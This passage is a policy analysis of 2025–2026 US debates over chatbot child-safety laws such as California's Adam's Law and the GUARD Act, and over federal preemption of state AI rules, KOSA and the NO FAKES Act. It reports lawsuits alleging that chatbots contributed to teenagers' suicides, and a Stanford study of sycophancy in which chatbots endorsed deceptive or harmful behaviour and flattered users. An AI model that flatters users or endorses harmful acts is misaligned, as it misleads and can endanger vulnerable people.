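Newsom had promised in his veto message to work on another bill. Early in 2026, Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. They dropped it after other child safety and civil society groups objected to its content and to bypassing the legislature. Lawmakers then built on the measure's framework in Senate Bill 1119, which they named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT.

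The bill passed the state senate by 39 votes to 0 and the assembly by 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It requires operators to assess a companion chatbot's risks before releasing it, undergo independent audits, and notify a parent of a credible threat of imminent self-harm. Only a parent can change certain default settings, including limits on how long a child may use the chatbot. A June version of the bill set those limits at one hour per conversation and two hours per day. Families can sue over some violations.

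Adam's Law avoids the main problem with AB 1064. An operator is liable if it fails to take reasonable measures against harmful output, such as encouragement of self-harm, romantic roleplay or emotional manipulation, but it does not have to guarantee that its chatbot will never produce any. OpenAI supported the law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). But the American Innovators Network told the legislature that the bill imposed disproportionate costs on startups, the same argument Withrow had made in 2021 about liability for websites.

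Padilla, a California legislator who co-wrote the new law, agrees with Withrow about the reach of the state's laws, and said that this one stood to become "the national blueprint". But Withrow gave one governor too much of the credit. In the ITIF report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and feared a patchwork of laws, which is a different problem from one state writing everyone's rules.

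### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act, the most restrictive proposal in Congress. The original version would have required age verification for any AI chatbot that "produces new expressive content or responses". It would also have banned anyone under 18 from using a companion chatbot, described in part as one that "provides adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs". Chatbots would have had to disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human, according to Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to commit self-harm or violence.

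The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Representatives Foushee and Moore announced a House version the same day. In late June the bill was still awaiting a full Senate vote. The House passed a separate child safety package that month, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences between the chambers left the future of federal rules unclear. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

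Shortly before the committee vote, R Street published *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice*. Its arguments closely follow Withrow's testimony on app stores, but his authorship is unconfirmed, so they are best credited to the institute.

R Street's constitutional argument is that courts allow blanket age checks only in narrow circumstances, such as for adult websites. That is more careful than Withrow's argument in Kansas, where he left the adult website ruling out of his testimony. R Street also relied on Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group. Jung expects the bill to fail because it would block much speech that minors have a right to receive and because there are less restrictive ways to protect them. But the argument depends on a chatbot's replies counting as speech, which courts have not settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's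 lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

R Street argued that the bill threatened privacy because it ruled out both estimating a user's age and taking the user's word for it, so adults would have to submit to biometric scans or upload identity documents. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites an example of this risk. In October 2025, a breach at a company that checked ages for the messaging platform Discord exposed the identity documents of 70,000 users.

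R Street cited a Pew Research survey which reported that a majority of American teenagers use chatbots and that more of them call the effect on their lives positive than negative. The survey also reported that teenagers regard chatbots as both a learning aid and entertainment. This is evidence against keeping teenagers away from chatbots in general, but using a chatbot for homework is different from using one for companionship. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* says nearly three-quarters of teenagers have used AI companions, which shows how common the products are but not whether they do any good. Even if most teenagers are content with chatbots, that is little evidence about the few who are in danger. Withrow's 2021 argument from a poll about Instagram had the same weakness.

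Lawmakers have since narrowed the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had warned that the earlier version could apply to nearly every AI chatbot or search tool. It describes the amended bill as focused on systems "designed to simulate emotional or interpersonal interactions", but still opposes it because companies offering them would have to verify users' ages. The change addresses much of R Street's concern about learning and preparation for work. The objections about privacy and parental choice remain, though the age checks would now affect fewer people.

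Narrowing also has a drawback for the sponsors, because a law limited to products designed for companionship might not cover ChatGPT, the general assistant Adam Raine was using. Companies have an interest in where that line falls. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

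### Can parents do the job?

R Street instead proposed leaving the decision to parents and helping them make it. It recommended the AWARE Act, a House bill under which the FTC would produce educational material about companion chatbots. It also praised a new Idaho law, Senate Bill 1227, which directs public schools to set guidelines for teaching students how generative AI works and how to use it safely, with resources for their parents.

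On June 16, 2026, Withrow joined an ITIF panel on the same theme, announced as *How to Protect Kids From Chatbots Without Bans* (2026). The other speakers came from ITIF, Cato, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Future of Privacy Forum. No speaker represented the bill's sponsors or the families who support it. The 2024 panel about conservatives and technology also had no speaker from the side under discussion.

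Those families, including Matt and Maria Raine, Megan Garcia and Mandi Furniss, were in the room when the Senate committee voted, according to National Parents Union's *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026). The Raines are suing OpenAI for the wrongful death of their 16-year-old son. Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025) reports their allegation that he developed a toxic relationship with the chatbot. Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer III died in Florida, brought the suit against Character.AI. A third teenager, Juliana Peralta of Colorado, began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the large technology companies, applauded the vote and urged the full Senate to act quickly.

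Some supporters claim more than the evidence shows. In a statement released by the Office of Representative Foushee (2026), Haley McNamara of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation said that chatbots had "coerced children into committing suicide". The lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to the deaths, and the cause of a suicide is hard to prove. R Street replies that the sponsors focus on a small number of worst cases and ignore everyone who benefits.

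There is some evidence that the deaths reflect a common fault in chatbots rather than freak accidents, which weakens that reply. The California committee's analysis describes a Stanford study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than human answers did. People who received such answers became more convinced that they were right and trusted the chatbot more, which gives companies a reason not to fix the fault. The study suggests that the problem lies partly in the product, where parents can do little about it, but it was not about suicidal teenagers and does not show how often flattery becomes dangerous.

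The education R Street proposes would have little effect in the cases that most worry the families. An FTC leaflet helps a parent who already suspects something, but a teenager who confides in a chatbot may be hiding the trouble from everyone else. Newsom made a similar point when he signed California's laws on chatbots and social media, saying that "parents can't compete" with the engineering and the algorithms. R Street's critique also contains no argument against the GUARD Act's criminal penalties, which punish companies for what their chatbots do to children and would still make sense if Congress dropped the ban and the age checks.

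Parental choice is a stronger argument against the ban itself. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) points out that the bill has no provision for parental consent. Even a careful parent who thought a companion chatbot was helping a shy 17-year-old practice conversation could not allow it.

The CHATBOT Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, relies on parental controls instead of a ban, which is much closer to what Withrow and R Street want. It had advanced out of the Senate Commerce Committee by August 10, 2026, when ITIF recommended combining meaningful parental controls with targeted safeguards and clear legal standards. Compulsory controls go further than R Street's education programs because companies have to build them whether or not parents ask. Under the June version of Adam's Law, for example, a parent would have received a warning within 12 hours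 of signs that a child was at substantial risk, even if the parent hadn't watched the conversations, but only if the child's account was linked to the parent's. A teenager who opens an account alone and lies about his age would not get this protection. To protect him, a company would have to find out how old its users are, and Withrow has opposed mandatory age checks since 2021.

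## Who should regulate AI: the 2026 dispute over state laws

Withrow had complained that California could write AI rules for the whole country, and he wanted Congress to preempt most state regulation. Republicans in Washington attempted preemption three times between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The third attempt had online safety bills attached, and Withrow opposed it.

The first attempt was a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, proposed in a budget bill. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the law firm Proskauer. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had led the push for the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican, worked out a five-year version with him, but their agreement collapsed. Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* partly credits her for the ban's defeat. She argued that Congress could not stop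 states from protecting their citizens until it passed a federal law such as her own bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

By November 2025 Republicans were circulating preemption language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but that failed too. President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for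 a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The third attempt became public on June 8 in Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026). Blackburn was negotiating a package with the White House that would combine preemption with the Senate version of KOSA, age verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized AI copies of people. The trade suited her because passing KOSA would remove the main reason she had resisted preemption a year earlier.

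### Why Withrow rejected the deal

Withrow responded three days later in the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills is a Bad Deal* (2026), written with Adam Thierer, a senior fellow there who had written about AI policy for much longer than Withrow. They urged companies, the public and policymakers to reject the package.

Withrow and Thierer thought the technology companies would get little from it. Nobody had published the terms, but the two doubted that the preemption would be comprehensive. They feared a "Swiss cheese" version, in which existing state rules stayed in force, states could add many more, and Congress added new federal minimum requirements. Companies would then have more rules to follow, although preemption is meant to reduce the number.

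In exchange for preemption, Congress would pass three bills that Withrow and Thierer considered unconstitutional: KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and the App Store Accountability Act. They repeated Withrow's usual objections about age checks and parental consent, and predicted that the bills would raise costs, weaken competition and lead to long court fights. They recommended the safety controls that Apple, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others already offer, but again gave no figures on how many families use them. They still wanted "some degree" of preemption, separately from these bills, which was a more modest request than Withrow had made on his own in November 2025.

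Their guess about the preemption was reasonable. In late June, Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that factions within the White House disagreed about how broad the preemption should be. But partial preemption had not always bothered Thierer. In the title of an R Street article published on June 30, 2025, he said that the Blackburn-Cruz compromise "Offers a Path Forward". He seems to have cared more about the online safety bills than about the gaps in preemption.

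The predicted court rulings could also help the companies. If judges struck down the three bills but left the preemption in place, the companies would have what they wanted while conceding much less, though only after years of litigation.

Other supporters of preemption also disliked the package. ITIF thought Congress had made a mistake by dropping the ten-year ban, but warned in *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) that combining the issues could sabotage the debate on each. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, said preemption on these terms would be a "Pyrrhic victory".

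### KOSA's duty of care

Withrow and Thierer thought KOSA would probably do the most damage. Its central provision is a duty of care, which would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps to avoid harming minors, including by causing anxiety, depression or addiction-like behavior. They argued that platforms would have to take down anything that could "conceivably promote" these vague harms, and that the FTC would in effect decide which speech broke the law. They added that the bill would indirectly force platforms to verify users' ages.

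Suppose a 19-year-old posts a lawful video about living with depression that frankly describes the worst months. It might comfort one teenager and make another feel worse, and the platform can't know which. If its software recommends the video to minors, the FTC could later call that careless, and the platform would have to defend its judgment about a video that earned it almost nothing. Removing the video and others like it is cheaper and safer. Withrow made the same argument about customer reviews in 2021.

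Blackburn responds that KOSA concerns product design. She told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that a "product design safety standard has to be there" and that the virtual world is the only industrial sector without one. On her account, a platform could meet its duty by turning off autoplay for minors without removing the video. This argument works for features such as autoplay and notifications, but less well for recommendations, because selecting the next video a teenager sees is both part of a product's design and a choice about speech.

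Withrow and Thierer still overstated the danger. They were describing the version the Senate passed in July 2024 (by 91 votes to 3, according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*). MediaPost's *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills* (2026) reports that the 2026 Senate bill would require platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors. A platform can take reasonable care without removing everything that might upset someone, but cautious companies may remove far more than the law requires because they cannot tell what the FTC will consider reasonable.

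### The NO FAKES Act and digital replicas

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and appearance. Someone who found an unauthorized "digital replica" online could demand that the platform remove it. In the R Street Institute article, Withrow and Thierer objected that the bill defines such replicas far too broadly and offers little recourse to people whose posts are taken down. They expected platforms to remove satire, historical representations and political cartoons.

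In *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, gives the example of a fourth-grade teacher who uses AI to make a video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. FIRE warns that the teacher could owe thousands of dollars in damages because the video looks too real.

Suppose the teacher posts the video online for other schools, and whoever controls the rights to Reagan's likeness complains. TechFreedom's *The NO FAKES Act Threatens Free Speech Online* says that a platform would have to remove the video after a single report, and that the bill lacks adequate provisions for restoring it, even if the platform later concludes that it was not an unauthorized deepfake. The teacher would have to go to court to get it back, and few teachers would do that for a classroom video. TechFreedom also considers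 the bill's exceptions for some kinds of speech too narrow. Even a broad exception would do little for the teacher if the platform removed the video without checking whether it applied.

FIRE was writing about the 2025 version. The Cato Institute says that the latest versions make only minor changes to earlier drafts.

Blackburn denied on the Senate floor that the bill threatens free speech. She described it as protection for creators and a tool against scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware, a Democratic co-sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", after hearings, technical review and committee votes. Blackburn has a good case about scams, but neither answer helps the teacher, who isn't deceiving anyone. A few senators raised First Amendment concerns when the Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June 2026, but thought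 they could resolve them before a full vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

### What happened to the deal

The package stalled within weeks. Axios reported in June that the House and Senate were still far from agreement and that children's safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws. On June 29 the House voted 267 to 117 for its own online safety package, which omitted the duty of care (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, KOSA's leading Democratic sponsor, had already called the House version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026).

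Blackburn and Cruz met Trump on July 20, and he did not endorse her package, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. Cruz told Trump that the package had no realistic path through the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

The two bills have since moved separately. On August 5 a Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA, sending it to the Senate floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The Senate and House would still have to settle their disagreement over the duty of care. On September 30 Blackburn tried to pass the NO FAKES Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. He had voted for the bill in committee, but now said that it was not ready and might cover satire such as The Onion's. His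 objection is very close to Withrow and Thierer's. Cruz pointed instead to his own law, which makes it a crime to publish real or AI-generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent. In 2021 Withrow and Yepez had suggested making "revenge porn" a crime.

A separate group of senators was working on an AI safety bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. At the end of November 2026, no federal statute preempted state AI laws.

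### Congress or the states?

Thierer had set out his own case for preemption in September 2025, before a House Judiciary subcommittee. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), he counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending nationwide, including over 130 in New York and almost 50 in California. Thierer argued that states cannot serve as laboratories for AI policy because companies everywhere must follow the rules of the strictest large state, so a state that prefers lighter rules never gets to test them. He thought the paperwork would hurt small companies most.

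Thierer proposed dividing AI regulation between the federal government and the states. Congress would preempt state rules on the most advanced models, known as frontier models, and on the laboratories that build them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee the safety and security of those models, with more money and authority if Congress chose to provide them. He favored federal oversight because, he argued, federal officials have technical expertise and classified intelligence that states lack. Congress would also stop states from requiring audits for algorithmic bias before anyone had shown harm. States would keep their general laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security, and could use them against harmful uses of AI. Thierer was less definite about children's safety, and suggested that federal and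 state officials agree on common standards and definitions.

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argued the opposite at the same hearing. In *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards* (2025), he said that states had led the regulation of technology for three decades, often because Congress would not act. Without state laws, he said, Americans would have no mandatory privacy policies in online commerce, no required notice of data breaches and no limits on the use of facial recognition without consent. He argued that nobody can yet foresee many of AI's harms, so it makes sense to let states try different rules and to legislate nationally after seeing the results. He also rejected the claim that regulation stifles innovation, arguing that people avoid technology they don't trust.

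Richards warned that AI is going into nearly every computer system, so a ban on state AI regulation could cover almost anything people do with a computer. This is a strong objection to the ten-year ban that the Senate had removed that summer, but a weaker one to Thierer's plan, which leaves general state laws alone. American technology companies grew up under both state privacy laws and Section 230, which overrides state law, so the history of the internet does not settle who should regulate AI.

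Thierer added a technical argument in early 2026, in an article written with Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute and published on the R Street Institute site. They wrote that a farmer can raise some pigs to California's standards and the rest differently, but no laboratory can afford to train a model to two sets of standards, let alone fifty. This is a good argument against state laws that dictate how companies train models, but it does not apply to many of the laws in dispute. A company can remind teenagers in California to take a break, or publish a safety plan, without retraining a model. Frazier and Thierer conceded that the frontier model laws in California and New York were more moderate than earlier drafts. They objected mainly to states setting the standards, and suggested that Congress federalize them.

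Colorado offers some evidence for each side. Its 2024 AI Act was the kind of law that Thierer feared, and Governor Jared Polis had asked Congress to preempt such laws. The legislature first delayed the act, and in May 2026 Polis signed a milder replacement based on notices to consumers. Richards could call this a state correcting its own mistake without help from Congress. But Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both gone to court over the law, so the change may have been partly a response to pressure. EPIC complained that the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements.

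The FRONTIER Act is the leading bill for the next Congress, which will have a Democratic House. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it to stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast. In November Trahan proposed a further concession, "floor preemption", which would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. This comes close to the "Swiss cheese" that Withrow and Thierer had warned about, though without KOSA or the NO FAKES Act attached.

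### Risks from advanced AI

Thierer's testimony on who should oversee the most advanced models is not evidence of Withrow's view. Their joint article of June 2026 does not mention catastrophic risk, federal testing of models, or alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Withrow's criticism of California's Senate Bill 53 is related, but it concerns who should judge whether new products are safe. Someone could share that objection whether they think the dangers of advanced AI are very large or very small, and whether they favor or oppose mandatory testing by a federal agency.
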